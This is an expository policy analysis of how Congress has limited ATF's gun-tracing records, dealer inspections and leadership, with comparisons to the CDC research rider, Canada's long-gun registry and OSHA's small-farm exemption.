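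Closed dealers are an exception, because the Gun Control Act requires a dealer that goes out of business with no successor to send its records to ATF within 30 days. By June 2025 the tracing centre was receiving about 6.8 million of these records a month and held about 1.3 billion images. In a letter, Representative Michael Cloud of Texas called the collection an "illegal, digital, searchable gun registry" (Cloud, 2026), and other members of Congress also regard it as a registry.

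GAO, Congress's audit office, examined the system in 2016 and found that it complied with the law. Staff can find a record by the dealer's licence number or the gun's serial number, but they can't search electronically for a person. GAO did criticise some other ATF systems, in a report subtitled "ATF Did Not Always Comply with the Appropriations Act Restriction". Gun owners therefore had some reason to distrust ATF, even if they were wrong about the largest database.

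### Searching by gun but not by person

The ban on searching matters once detectives know the buyer's name. Suppose they suspect that the person who bought the pistol has bought dozens of guns for a gang. ATF holds the closed dealers' records but can't search them by name to find the other guns. Detectives can still ask dealers who are in business, and a dealer must report any customer who buys more than one handgun within five business days. A careful trafficker would avoid these reports by spreading purchases over weeks and shops.

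The rider limits ATF's means but leaves its duty to investigate trafficking in place, so by the test of duty and means it partly weakens the agency. The harm to investigations is hard to measure, because it consists largely of leads that investigators never see. Gun owners get a fairly concrete protection in return, since an official can't quickly look up in these records which guns a particular citizen owns.

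### Records that last a day

A background check on a gun buyer creates another record. The dealer contacts the FBI's National Instant Criminal Background Check System, which looks for convictions and other legal bars and approves or refuses the sale. Within 24 hours of approving a sale, the FBI must destroy the information that identifies the buyer.

Sometimes the FBI learns a few days after approving a gun sale, perhaps from a late court record, that it should have refused. Cohen and Long (2025), in *Firearms*, explain that the rule requiring next-day destruction of approval records limits the FBI's ability to start recovering the gun in these cases. GAO estimated the effect before Congress imposed the rule, in *Potential Effects of Next-Day Destruction of NICS Background Check Records* (2002). The FBI was then keeping approval records for up to 90 days. In the first six months of that policy,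 it used them to begin 235 attempts to retrieve guns, and GAO found that it could not have begun 228 of them under next-day destruction. That number is small compared with the millions of checks the system runs, but each case involved a buyer whom the FBI had approved in error.

Destroying the records of approved buyers also helps dishonest dealers. As Giffords explains, a dealer can submit the name of a person with a clean record, then sell the gun to someone who would fail the check. An ATF inspector could catch this by comparing the dealer's forms with the names the FBI checked, but the FBI destroys the names of approved buyers within a day.

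In 2026 ATF voluntarily proposed destroying more records. It has always kept closed dealers' records indefinitely, but under the proposed rule it would destroy them 20 or 30 years after receiving them. Dealers still in business could discard most sales records 20 or 30 years after the sale. ATF argued that the cost to dealers of keeping old records outweighs the benefit to police, and that destroying some would "alleviate concerns" about a registry. Members of Congress had already introduced a bill to make ATF destroy all the closed dealers' records.

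Chelsea Parsons, who in 2015 had wanted to merge ATF into the FBI, argued against the plan in *ATF Proposal Would Make Older Crime Guns Untraceable* (2026), published on a website run by the gun-control group Everytown. Parsons pointed out that more than 50,000 traces in 2025 relied on closed dealers' records over 20 years old. ATF stressed that records this old were used in only 20 percent of traces involving closed dealers' records, down from 39 percent in 2011. The share fell because tracing grew, even though the number of traces using these older records rose from 41,652 to 50,869.

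The rule would not stop all of those traces at once, because the period for closed dealers starts when ATF receives the records. If a shop sold a gun in 1995 and closed in 2015, ATF could trace that gun until at least 2035. ATF's text also understates the benefit of keeping records for 30 years instead of 20. It puts the benefit at "almost 10,000" traces a year, but ATF's table for 2024 shows 20,543 successful traces that used records between 20 and 30 years old. Three House Democrats (Lee, Frost and Mfume, 2026) objected to the plan in May as a threat to public safety.

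### The Tiahrt amendments

Until the early 2000s ATF shared much of its trace data. It published reports on guns traced in particular cities between 1997 and 2000, without naming dealers, and gave researchers more detailed data under contract after a five-year delay. In February 2000 it reported that about 1,020 dealers, or 1.2 percent of the total, accounted for more than half of the traces to dealers in 1998. ATF used this finding to decide which dealers to inspect. Gun-control groups used such data to publish lists of "bad apple" dealers, and cities used it to sue the gun industry.

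Chicago was one of those cities. It asked for the data under the Freedom of Information Act, and in 2002 a federal appeals court rejected ATF's reasons for refusing. While the case was still before the courts, Congress attached a rider that barred ATF from disclosing the data. The rider is named after Todd Tiahrt, a Republican representative from Kansas who sponsored the fiscal 2004 version in committee. Between fiscal 2003 and 2007, ATF gave trace data only to agencies that needed it for a criminal investigation within their jurisdiction.

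Congress softened the text for fiscal 2008. The new version states that police forces may exchange trace data with one another and that ATF may publish aggregate statistics on trafficking. Congress kept the limits on using trace data in lawsuits. The data are "immune from legal process" and inadmissible in civil cases, except in ATF's own enforcement proceedings. Congress also made the limits permanent.

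The aggregate data support useful research. *Firearm laws and the network of firearm movement among US states* used traces from 2010 to 2017 to map the flow of crime guns between states. States with more gun laws supplied guns to fewer other states and received guns from more states. But researchers can't use state totals to identify a shop or to learn whether exposing it changes how it behaves.

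### A gun shop near Milwaukee

Badger Outdoors, a shop just outside Milwaukee, drew publicity in 1999 as one of the country's largest sources of guns later traced to crime. That May it stopped selling the small, cheap handguns that criminals favoured. Daniel Webster, a gun-policy researcher at Johns Hopkins University, and colleagues found that the number of crime guns the shop had recently sold then fell by about three quarters.

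In *Temporal Association Between Federal Gun Laws and the Diversion of Guns*, Webster, Vernick and colleagues (2012) counted the guns from one shop that reached criminals within a year of sale. The number roughly tripled, rising by 203 percent, after the Tiahrt limits changed federal law in 2003. They suggested that the shop had less reason to be careful once the public could no longer learn how many crime guns it sold.

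A time series of one dealer can show that a change was large and when it began. Because the shop is compared with itself, its location and ordinary customers can't explain a sudden rise. The earlier fall after bad publicity also fits the explanation. But the method can't separate the effect of the Tiahrt limits from that of other events in the same period. Within about a year, Congress forbade ATF to require dealer inventories and ordered background-check records destroyed within 24 hours, and in 2005 it shielded the industry from many lawsuits. The managers may also have relaxed their standards for reasons unrelated to federal policy. And an already notorious shop may have reacted differently from an ordinary one.

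A stronger study would compare many dealers, some with more to fear from publicity than others. The Tiahrt limits make that difficult, because outside researchers can no longer get trace data for named dealers across the country.

*Trends and Sources of Crime Guns in California* linked guns that police recovered between 2010 and 2021 to the dealers who had sold them. Ten percent of dealers accounted for 95 percent of the crime guns, but the concentration was much weaker after adjustment for how many guns each dealer sold. A busy shop will have many traces even if its staff are careful. This supports ATF's long-standing warning that a high number of traces doesn't prove wrongdoing, and it is a reason to publish sales figures alongside any trace counts that are published.

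### The clause that stopped gun research

A data limit can also stop an agency from producing knowledge. In the early 1990s the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, funded studies of gun injuries. One of them, by Arthur Kellermann and colleagues in 1993, found almost three times the odds of a homicide in homes where a gun was kept. The National Rifle Association and its allies in Congress accused the agency of campaigning against guns. They had some grounds for suspicion, because Mark Rosenberg, who led CDC's injury centre, had told a newspaper in 1994 that the public should come to see guns as it had cigarettes.

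In 1996 Congress added a rider named after Jay Dickey, a Republican representative from Arkansas. It barred CDC from using its injury prevention money "to advocate or promote gun control". Congress also cut $2.6 million from the injury centre's budget, the sum the centre had spent on gun research the year before, and later directed the same amount to brain injury work.

The rider's text forbids lobbying but not research. The CDC kept counting gun deaths and built a reporting system for violent deaths, but for more than twenty years it funded hardly any studies of why people shoot one another or how to prevent it.

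The wording gave officials no way to tell where research ended and advocacy began. If a study found that a safe-storage law saved lives, a hostile member of Congress could call its publication promotion. An official who approved such a grant risked a complaint under the Antideficiency Act and another cut to the centre's budget, from which Congress had already taken $2.6 million. Rejecting the grant avoided both risks. Kellermann and Frederick Rivara wrote in *Silencing the Science on Gun Research* (2013) that nobody in the federal government was willing to risk a career or the agency's funding to find out what the clause allowed.

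Congress extended the rider to the whole Department of Health and Human Services for fiscal 2012, so it also covered the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research. In January 2013, after the shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School, President Obama directed CDC to resume research, but Congress provided no money for it.

In *Funding and Publication of Research on Gun Violence and Other Leading Causes of Death* (2017), David Stark and Nigam Shah estimated how much federal research money and how many publications each of the 30 leading causes of death in the United States would have if both rose in line with deaths. Gun violence received about $22 million between 2004 and 2014, or 1.6 percent of the $1.4 billion expected from its death toll. Researchers published 1,738 papers on it, or 4.5 percent of the expected number.

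These figures show that gun research was small, but not how much of the gap the rider caused. Research on falls was even further behind on funding, though no rider restrained it. American funders of medical research spend little on injuries compared with diseases, so gun research would probably have lagged anyway. The number of deaths from a cause also doesn't determine how much useful research there is to do on it.

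Dickey came to regret the outcome. In 2012 the former congressman and Rosenberg, his opponent in 1996, wrote together in the *Washington Post* that the government should fund research on gun violence. In March 2018 Congress kept the rider but noted, in the statement accompanying that year's spending act, that the health secretary had said CDC had authority to study the causes of gun violence. It provided no money for the research until fiscal 2020, when it gave $25 million, split equally between CDC and NIH. It kept that total through fiscal 2025.

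The money ended the drought although the rider's wording hardly changed, which suggests that fear and lack of funds had caused most of it. CDC's capacity to do the work then faced a different threat. In April 2025 the health department laid off many of the injury centre's violence-prevention staff, and the president's budget for fiscal 2026 proposed closing the centre.

### Why gun owners, dealers and police wanted the limits

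Gun owners' main fear is that a government with a list of guns will one day use it to confiscate them. The registry bans respond to that fear, and so does the search ban, since a file that staff could search by name would work like a registry. Parsons calls the worry unfounded because four provisions of federal law already forbid a registry. A gun owner could reply that critics want to loosen those same provisions, and that a later Congress could repeal them while the records still existed.

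Privacy is a strong reason to protect buyers' names but a weaker one for hiding dealers' trace counts, which ATF could publish without naming any customer. Gun Owners of America's *ATF’s Repeated Violations of the Tiahrt Amendments Cannot Go Unpunished* gives a franker reason, arguing that opponents would use the data to sue busy urban shops and that it "can make all the difference" in such cases. In the group's view, Mexico's suit against Smith & Wesson, which the Supreme Court rejected in 2025, might have continued if Mexico had had the data.

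That is a reason for secrecy if the suits lack merit. Defending a weak case can ruin a small business, and a raw trace count would mislead a jury about a shop that sells many guns. But secrecy also protects dealers who did break the law. Some victims have won without the national data. In 2015 a Milwaukee jury ordered Badger Guns, the successor to Badger Outdoors, to pay nearly $6 million to two police officers. A man had shot them with a pistol that someone else had bought for him at the shop.

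The police argument is that if the public could see trace requests as officers made them, a trafficker could learn that detectives had recovered a particular gun and were looking for its buyer. This concern doesn't depend on anyone's view of guns. ATF and the Fraternal Order of Police, the largest police union, supported the Tiahrt limits, while a coalition of 210 mayors led by Michael Bloomberg of New York opposed them. ATF's earlier practice of waiting five years before releasing data to researchers largely met the union's concern, at least for cases that had closed by then.

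The limits remain hard to apply. Under President Biden, ATF answered an information request by naming more than 1,300 firearm businesses, and gun-control groups used the data to map shops, including those of Senator Ted Budd and Representative Andrew Clyde, the sponsor of several ATF riders. *Second Amendment Must be Safeguarded Against Overreach* (2026), the House Oversight Committee's summary of a May 2026 hearing, describes such releases as violations of the Tiahrt limits. In a separate case, ATF sent records to Gun Owners of America by mistake, then got a court order that stopped the group from using them. ATF's director, Robert Cekada, blamed that leak on outdated software and deep staff cuts in the office that handles information requests.

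Cekada also said that when city leaders make their police hand over trace data, ATF can enforce the limits only by cutting that department off from tracing, which hurts its investigations. The subcommittee's chairman, Clay Higgins of Louisiana, wants to move the limits on trace data out of appropriations and into a separate statute.

### Canada's long-gun registry

Canada collected the records that American law forbids. A 1995 law required owners to register ordinary rifles and shotguns, as they already did handguns. The registry became notorious for its cost. The government first predicted a net cost of about 2 million Canadian dollars, but in 2002 the auditor general reported that the wider firearms programme would cost more than 1 billion by 2005. Rural owners resented the registry, while police chiefs defended it as a tool that officers used every day.

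Stephen Harper's Conservatives won a majority in 2011 on a promise to end Canada's long-gun registry. The Ending the Long-gun Registry Act, which took effect in April 2012, removed the duty to register these guns and ordered officials to destroy the existing records, which covered about 7 million guns, as soon as feasible. Owners still needed a licence, and handguns stayed registered.

By the test of duty and means, this was control, because Parliament openly ended the duty along with the records. Destroying the records went further than repeal, because a later Parliament could restore registration by passing a bill but would have to collect the data again. Quebec wanted its share of the records for its own registry and went to court to save them. The rest were destroyed by the end of 2012. In March 2015 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled against Quebec five to four, holding that Parliament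 could destroy what it had created, so Quebec had to build its registry without the records.

Destroying the records also removed evidence about how the government had carried out the law. The information commissioner, who oversees public access to government records, found that the federal police had destroyed data that a citizen had already requested. Parliament then retroactively exempted the records from the access rules.

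Later events gave some support to both sides. In May 2020 Justin Trudeau's government banned about 1,500 models of what it called assault-style firearms. Officials had records of the AR-15 rifles on the list, because those had always needed registration, but no federal record of who owned the Ruger Mini-14s, which had counted as ordinary rifles since before 2012. The gun owners who had said that a registry would make confiscation easier were right. But the police had lost a way to trace ordinary rifles. Since May 2022 Canadian shops have had to keep records of ordinary rifle sales for 20 years, and police generally need a court's authorization to see them. This is close to the American system, in which dealers hold the files and the government asks for them one gun at a time.

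## How do limits on inspections change what a regulator can enforce?

Congress bars ATF from keeping a central file of gun sales, so most of the evidence about whether a dealer obeys the law stays in the dealer's shop, and ATF has to send someone to look at it. Its industry operations investigators, who carry no guns and can't make arrests, compare the dealer's logbook with the stock on the shelves and read the forms that buyers filled in. Congress limits how often they may visit and what ATF may require the dealer to count. It also decides what ATF must prove before it can revoke a licence and how many investigators ATF can afford.

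### One routine visit a year

Until 1986 ATF could enter a dealer's premises during business hours, without a warrant, as often as it chose. The Firearm Owners' Protection Act of that year allowed one routine inspection in any twelve months. ATF's *§ 478.23 Right of entry and examination*, the regulation that applies the limit, lets an officer come back sooner in four situations:

- ATF has traced a gun in a criminal investigation to the shop and wants to see the records for that gun. Congress added this exception in 1994.
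- ATF is making reasonable inquiries in a criminal investigation of someone other than the dealer.
- ATF needs to find out what happened to a particular gun in a genuine criminal investigation.
- A magistrate has issued a warrant, after ATF showed reasonable cause to believe that the dealer broke the law and that evidence of it is on the premises.

The 1986 act also made it harder to revoke a licence. Congress inserted the word "willfully" before "violated" in the revocation clause, according to the notes to the U.S. Code that CustomsMobile reproduces. A dealer who appeals to a federal court now gets a fresh decision from the judge, who may consider evidence that nobody raised at ATF's own hearing. If a criminal court acquits a dealer, ATF can't revoke the licence on the same facts.

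*Inspections of Firearms Dealers* (2004), a review by the Justice Department's Inspector General, describes wilfulness as intentional disregard of a legal duty or indifference to it. One flagrant act can be enough to show wilfulness, such as selling a gun to someone the dealer knows is buying it for a person legally barred from having one. More often, ATF relies on many violations or on violations that continue after a warning.

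Careless gun dealers usually get a warning first, and a routine follow-up can't begin until a year after the first inspection started. If the second visit finds the same faults, the ATF investigator can recommend revocation, but lawyers then review the case and the dealer can ask for a hearing. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Review of ATF's Federal Firearms Licensee Inspection Program* (2013) examined 453 revocations from fiscal 2005 to 2010. A third took more than a year from the local director's recommendation to the final notice, and 41 took more than two years. Nearly all of these dealers could keep selling guns in the meantime.

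### Why dealers wanted the limit

In *United States v. Biswell* (1972), the Supreme Court held that ATF needed no warrant to inspect a gun dealer. After that, little except ATF's own restraint stopped an inspector who disliked a dealer from returning every week. Dealers and collectors complained to Congress of harassment, and in 1982 a Senate Judiciary subcommittee called the enforcement tactics that the gun laws made possible "constitutionally, legally, and practically reprehensible". A yearly limit on inspections, with exceptions for criminal cases, is a moderate answer to that complaint, and Congress passed it openly as an amendment to the Gun Control Act.

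Dealers also say that most violations are paperwork errors. In ATF's *Fact Sheet* for fiscal 2025, the ten most common violations all concern records, forms or reports. Investigators cited 40,763 failures to keep the main logbook accurate, complete and up to date, and 10,336 missing signatures by dealers. More than half of the inspections found no violations. The Outdoor Wire's *ATF ‘Zero-Tolerance’ Report Shows Imperative of Trump’s Decision to Ditch Policy* argues that such errors, which inspectors note for correction, are not wilful lawbreaking.

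They probably aren't in most cases, but traces depend on some of this paperwork. The same list includes 23,415 failures to obtain a completed Form 4473, without which detectives may not find the buyer, and 6,608 failures to report a multiple handgun sale, where a report might have exposed a trafficker. ATF's totals don't show how many of these failures were mistakes and how many hid a sale.

### The cap or the staff?

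If the yearly cap were what limited ATF inspections, investigators would visit nearly every licensee nearly every year. The average number of years between visits is the number of licensees divided by the number of inspections per year.

| Fiscal year | Licensees | Investigators | Compliance inspections | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | About 104,000 | 498 (August 2003) | 4,581 | 22.7 years |
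| 2011 | 123,587 | 624 | 10,416 | 11.9 years |
| 2025 | 127,739 | 722 | 8,472 | 15.1 years |

The 2025 gap between inspections overstates the problem because 49,984 of the licensees are collectors of old or unusual guns, whom ATF has tended to leave alone. Excluding them leaves 77,755 businesses and a gap of 9.2 years. Even if ATF had inspected only the 52,001 retail dealers and pawnbrokers, it would have needed about six years to reach them all. At the 2025 pace of about twelve inspections per investigator, ATF would need some 6,600 investigators, nine times as many as it has, to visit every business as often as the law allows.

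Both Inspector General reviews found staff shortages. In the early 2000s ATF aimed to inspect every licensee at least once every three years, and it told Congress that this would take 1,235 inspectors. The 2004 review estimated 984, based on how long inspections had actually taken. It estimated 788 if ATF could streamline its procedures and cut the average inspection to 40 hours. In a random sample of 100 licensees, 23 had never had an inspection of any kind. ATF had cited another in 1985 for selling a rifle to a minor and had not inspected it since.

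By the 2013 review, 58 percent of licensees had gone five years without an inspection. Inspecting each of them once every five years would have taken 1.14 million hours a year. ATF had 940,500 hours for all its inspections, including those of new applicants and explosives companies.

The latest figures fit the same explanation. ATF's *Fact Sheet* (2025) lists 857 investigators for fiscal 2024, so the number fell by 16 percent in a year. Compliance inspections fell by 13 percent, from the 9,696 ATF reported for 2024. Each investigator did about as many inspections as before, but ATF had fewer investigators.

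Management also affects how many inspections ATF completes. Investigators averaged almost 17 compliance inspections each in 2011 and fewer than 12 in 2025. The 2013 review found that an inspection took 28 hours on average in the Kansas City division and 90 in Baltimore, and it could not explain why. The 2004 review found that divisions that spent longer on inspections did not refer noticeably more crimes for investigation. But even at the 2011 pace, ATF's present staff would need more than ten years to inspect every licensee.

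Congress also affects how many licensees there are to inspect. In 1993 it raised the basic dealer's fee from $10 a year to $200 for the first three years. The higher fee and stricter licensing rules helped reduce the number of dealers and pawnbrokers from 258,607 in 1992 to 73,044 in 2001, according to the Congressional Research Service. A rider that Congress first passed for fiscal 2004 and later made permanent has the opposite effect, because it stops ATF from refusing someone a licence for doing hardly any business.

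Congress set a minimum frequency for inspections of explosives companies instead of a maximum. The Safe Explosives Act of 2002 requires ATF to inspect most explosives licensees at least once every three years, and the investigators who do this also inspect firearms licensees. In fiscal 2025 they made 3,304 inspections for 8,955 explosives licensees and permit holders, an average of one every 2.7 years for each. They found no violations in 83 percent of those inspections, compared with 54 percent of firearms inspections. The minimum takes investigators away from firearms, where they find violations more often, although an accident with badly stored explosives could kill many people at once.

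### Where the cap does bind

The cap matters most for dealers whom ATF already suspects, because those are the dealers it would be most useful to revisit quickly. In fiscal 2025, 1,224 inspections ended in a warning letter or a warning conference, at which the dealer has to meet ATF officials. These dealers make up under 2 percent of licensed businesses, and ATF can't make a routine check on any of them for a year unless the dealer consents. ATF sometimes gets around the limit by letting a dealer who faces revocation keep the licence in return for accepting extra inspections.

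The cap also prevents ATF from concentrating its visits on the dealers with the most traces. Four visits a year to each of the roughly 1,020 dealers behind most of the 1998 traces would take about 4,100 inspections, less than half of the 2025 total. ATF has the staff to do this, but the law allows only one full inspection of each dealer a year, plus visits limited to particular guns. Some of the extra visits would be wasted on shops that have many traces only because they sell many guns.

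ATF has not always known whether it was focusing on the right dealers. It told its field offices to prioritize inspections of high-risk dealers, but the 2013 review found that its computer system had no code to identify those inspections.

### Counting the guns

The inventory rider adds to the staffing problem. Since fiscal 2004 it has barred ATF from spending money on any rule "requiring a physical inventory" of a licensed business, and Congress made it permanent in 2013. A dealer must record each gun that arrives or leaves, but doesn't have to check that the guns on the shelves match those records.

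Dealers must report a lost or stolen gun within 48 hours of discovering it is missing. A dealer who never takes inventory may not discover this until an ATF investigator counts the guns, perhaps nine years later. By then the theft is hard to solve, and nobody can tell whether someone stole the gun or a clerk sold it without a form. Dealers reported losing 174,679 guns to theft or poor record-keeping between 2004 and 2011.

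Dealers object that a full inventory could close a large shop for a day or more, but many already count their stock for business reasons and would lose little from a rule requiring it. The rider mainly protects dealers who don't count, and it shifts the work to investigators, who already have too few hours. No statute ever required inventories, so Congress blocked a rule that ATF might have written. Dealers must still keep an accurate logbook, but ATF can't require the count that would be the easiest way to check it.

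### What a dealer stands to lose

Economists usually estimate the strength of a deterrent by multiplying the chance of a penalty by its size. In fiscal 2025 a licensed business had about an 11 percent chance of being inspected, and about 1 percent of inspections ended with a recommendation to revoke the license. A business's chance of facing such a recommendation that year was therefore roughly one in 940.

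Most dealers are honest, so the chance that a dishonest one loses its licence is more informative than the chance for dealers overall. Suppose a licence is worth $500,000 and an inspection of a crooked shop has an even chance of ending in revocation. With an 11 percent annual chance of inspection, the owner's expected loss is about $27,000 a year. An owner who makes more than that from illegal sales still profits, leaving aside the risk of prison. If ATF inspected every year, as the law permits, the expected loss would be $250,000.

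These invented figures do not account for ATF's efforts to select suspicious shops for inspection, or for dealers who give up their licences under pressure. In 2025, a further 881 inspections ended with the dealer surrendering the licence or out of business, but ATF counts the two outcomes together.

ATF also has few penalties between a warning and closure. A 2004 Inspector General review found that ATF could fine a dealer or suspend a licence only if the dealer had skipped a background check on a customer who would have failed it. A fine for a sloppy logbook would be easier to impose than closure and easier for a dealer to survive, and the review recommended that ATF keep seeking the power to levy one.

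### Zero tolerance and its end

Presidents can change the penalties for violations without Congress or extra inspections. Under the Biden administration's zero-tolerance policy, ATF sought to revoke the licence of any gun dealer who wilfully committed one of five serious violations. The Trace (2024), a news outlet that covers gun violence, reported that ATF revoked three times as many licences in fiscal 2022 as in the year before while inspecting a similar number of shops. Revocations rose from 88 in 2022 to 157 in 2023 and 195 in 2024.

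The Trump administration repealed the policy in April 2025. Recommended revocations fell to 83 that fiscal year, which included some months under the old rules, while warning conferences rose from 214 to 547. Dealers' conduct probably hadn't changed much, since the share of inspections that found no violations stayed at 54 percent, but ATF had changed how it responded to violations.

Some evidence supports the gentler approach. Revocations and refused renewals fell from 125 in 2004 to 71 in 2011 as ATF moved towards warnings, and over the same years the share of inspected licensees in compliance rose from 51 to 62 percent. One ATF supervisor told the Inspector General that a warning conference was a "wakeup call" for most dealers. But ATF was also changing how it chose dealers to inspect, which could have moved the compliance rate in either direction.

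The NSSF's training slides for dealers list the changes since January 2025 as good for the industry. ATF says the changes shift its effort towards violent crime, cartels and the people who supply them with guns. The Smoking Gun, Everytown's website, disputes this, pointing out that ATF recommended 28 percent fewer firearms cases for prosecution in fiscal 2025 than the year before.

In April 2026 ATF announced 32 proposed and final rules that loosen regulation of the gun trade. Its director, Robert Cekada, and chief counsel, Robert Leider, defended the changes in September at a gun-rights conference where past speakers had called for abolishing ATF. Lickenbrock (2026), in *ATF Leaders Pander to Gun Rights Groups at 2026 Conference*, concludes from their statements that ATF no longer cares to enforce the law against the industry. ATF still inspected more than 8,000 licensees in fiscal 2025,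 so this conclusion, which comes from a gun-control group, goes too far for that year. But ATF now has fewer investigators than the 834 posts Congress was funding in 2016, and a later administration that wanted strict enforcement would first have to hire and train more.

### Workplaces and small farms

OSHA has even more places to visit, since it and its state partners are responsible for most private workplaces in the United States. The AFL-CIO, the main American trade-union federation, calculated in the 2024 edition of *Death on the Job* that federal inspectors would need 186 years to visit every workplace they cover once. The largest fine for an ordinary serious violation was $16,550 in 2025. At that fine, an employer with a one in 186 chance of a visit each year would expect to lose about $89 a year by ignoring one serious hazard. The real odds vary widely because OSHA concentrates on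 dangerous industries and responds to complaints and deaths.

Since 1976 Congress has used a budget rider to bar OSHA from spending money to enforce any safety rule on a farm that has ten or fewer employees and no temporary labour camp. OSHA can't inspect such a farm even after a worker dies there. This is a clear case of weakening, because the Occupational Safety and Health Act still obliges the farmer to keep the workplace safe but OSHA can't enforce that duty. Other small employers have a narrower exemption, which spares those in industries with low injury rates from routine safety inspections but still lets OSHA investigate complaints and deaths.

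Members of Congress from farm states thought OSHA's early rules were petty and better suited to factories, and a family with two hired hands can't employ a safety manager. States that run their own safety programmes may inspect small farms if they use only state money.

The rider's supporters have also opposed efforts to narrow it. In 2011 OSHA advised its inspectors that storing grain after the harvest didn't count as farming. This would have let them inspect grain bins on small farms, where workers can sink into the grain and suffocate. Forty-three senators objected, and OSHA withdrew the advice in 2014.

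### What an inspection achieves

Deterrence calculations treat fear of a penalty as the only way an inspection works. They leave out any direct effect on the places inspected, which is hard to measure because inspectors usually go where something has already gone wrong. A factory inspected after a bad year will often do better the next year, whether or not the inspection helped.

California's workplace safety agency provided a way around this problem by choosing some workplaces in high-hazard industries at random for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson, *Science*, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen.

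Injury rates fell 9.4 percent at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell 26 percent. The researchers valued the saving at about $355,000 per inspection over five years. They found no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales or were more likely to close. For an employer in a dangerous trade, a visit that leads to repairs seems to be worth far more than one would guess from expected fines of $89 a year.

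The result may not carry over to gun dealers. An employer who prevents injuries saves on insurance and lost working days, so an inspector can point out repairs that pay for themselves. A dealer who stops selling to traffickers loses those sales and saves nothing, so inspectors would have to rely more on the threat that the dealer will lose its licence.

ATF could measure what an inspection achieves by inspecting another random sample of licensees and then comparing how many crime guns later came from the shops it had visited and the shops it had not. It ordered its field divisions to inspect such a sample in December 2003, to estimate how many licensees obeyed the law. Outside researchers couldn't repeat the comparison, because the Tiahrt limits keep the trace data for named dealers inside ATF.

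## What happens when a regulator has no confirmed head or no quorum?

Whoever runs an agency decides how its inspectors spend their time and whether a bad inspection leads to a warning or a lost licence. ATF has usually had an acting director, because the Senate has confirmed only three directors since the post began requiring its consent in 2006. Federal law lets an acting head use nearly all of the absent head's powers, but it doesn't provide for acting members on most commissions, which can lose the power to make decisions when too many seats are empty.

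### How ATF's top job became hard to fill

Until 2006 the attorney general appointed ATF's director without Senate approval. That March Congress renewed the Patriot Act, the main counter-terrorism law of 2001, and Representative James Sensenbrenner, a Wisconsin Republican, inserted a provision requiring Senate confirmation (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2013). According to Giffords' *What Is the ATF*, the National Rifle Association had lobbied for the change. The carelessly drafted amendment referred to a section that Congress had moved elsewhere in the U.S. Code two months earlier. The code's editors applied it anyway to reflect Congress's "probable intent", according to notes on govinfo, the government's publishing site.

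The Senate confirms the heads of the FBI and the DEA, so a senator could fairly ask why the head of ATF, whose agents also make arrests, should be exempt. But ATF nominees face a well-organized lobby, part of which wants a weak agency, and until November 2013 they also needed 60 votes to overcome a filibuster.

Carl Truscott, the last director to take the job without a Senate vote, left in August 2006. Presidents have since nominated seven people.

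| Nominee | President and year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Sullivan | Bush, 2007 | Idaho's two senators blocked a vote |
| Andrew Traver | Obama, 2010 | No hearing in more than two years |
| B. Todd Jones | Obama, 2013 | Confirmed 31 July 2013, 53 to 42; left March 2015 |
| Chuck Canterbury | Trump, 2019 | Withdrawn in May 2020 |
| David Chipman | Biden, 2021 | Withdrawn in September 2021 |
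| Steven Dettelbach | Biden, 2022 | Confirmed 12 July 2022, 48 to 46; left January 2025 |
| Robert Cekada | Trump, 2025 | Confirmed 29 April 2026, 59 to 39 |

From Truscott's departure to early December 2026, ATF had a confirmed director for about 4.8 of 20.3 years, leaving it without one roughly 76 percent of the time. By comparison, Anne Joseph O'Connell's "Vacant Offices" (*Southern California Law Review*, 2009) found that Senate-confirmed posts lacked a confirmed occupant 15 to 25 percent of the time on average between 1977 and 2005.

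### Who left it empty

The Senate caused only part of the vacancy. The gaps between nominations add up to about nine of the fifteen and a half vacant years, and in those years senators had no nominee to consider. The longest gap ran from Jones's departure in March 2015 to Canterbury's nomination in May 2019. President Obama nominated nobody in the last 22 months of his term, and President Trump nominated nobody for more than two years after taking office.

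Presidents may have avoided nominations they expected to lose, so the count probably understates the Senate's influence. The Washington Times (2022) noted that Trump and Biden each withdrew a nominee after resistance from their own side. Some Republicans doubted Canterbury's commitment to gun rights, while Chipman, who had worked for Giffords, couldn't win over enough of the senators who usually voted with the Democrats.

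Voting down a nominee is ordinary democratic control, since senators take a position and can be held accountable for it. Refusing ATF nominee Traver a hearing for two years looks more like weakening the agency. It left ATF with the same duties but no confirmed director, and no senator had to vote. A president can do the same damage by nominating nobody.

### What an acting head may do

The Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 governs most temporary appointments to Senate-confirmed posts. It allows three kinds of people to serve as an acting official, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Vacancies Act* (2026) explains:

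- The "first assistant", normally the deputy, takes over automatically. ATF's deputy, Thomas Brandon, did so in April 2015.
- The president may instead choose someone whom the Senate has confirmed to another post. Dan Driscoll was acting director of ATF while also serving as secretary of the Army.
- The president may also choose a senior employee who worked at the agency for at least 90 days in the year before the vacancy.

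An acting official may serve for 210 days, or about 300 if the vacancy exists when a new president takes office. The period runs from the start of the vacancy, so replacing one acting official with another doesn't restart it. An acting official may also serve while a first or second nomination is pending, even if the president makes the nomination after the 210 days have run out. If the Senate rejects or returns the nomination, another 210 days begin. So if the Senate delays a vote on a nominee it dislikes, it can prolong the tenure of an acting official it never approved for the job.

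A nominee to head an agency usually can't also be its acting head. Cekada became ATF's deputy director after Dettelbach had left, about a year before his own confirmation, so he didn't qualify for the exception for long-serving deputies. Driscoll stayed on as acting director until the Senate voted.

Within these limits, an acting head has the same legal authority as a confirmed one and can sign rules and revoke licences. Acting heads don't have to meet the qualifications that a statute sets for the post. Lawfare's *Pulte’s Appointment Shows Flaws in the Vacancies Act* (2026) urges Congress to close this gap.

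If an official serves outside the limits, the official's acts have "no force or effect", and later approval cannot make them valid. But several appeals courts apply this rule only to duties that an official may not delegate. One of them conceded that this leaves the law with a "vanishingly small" reach, because agency heads can delegate most of their duties. ATF is an extreme case because Congress gave most powers under the gun laws to the attorney general, who delegated them to the bureau, so little of its work legally depends on having a director.

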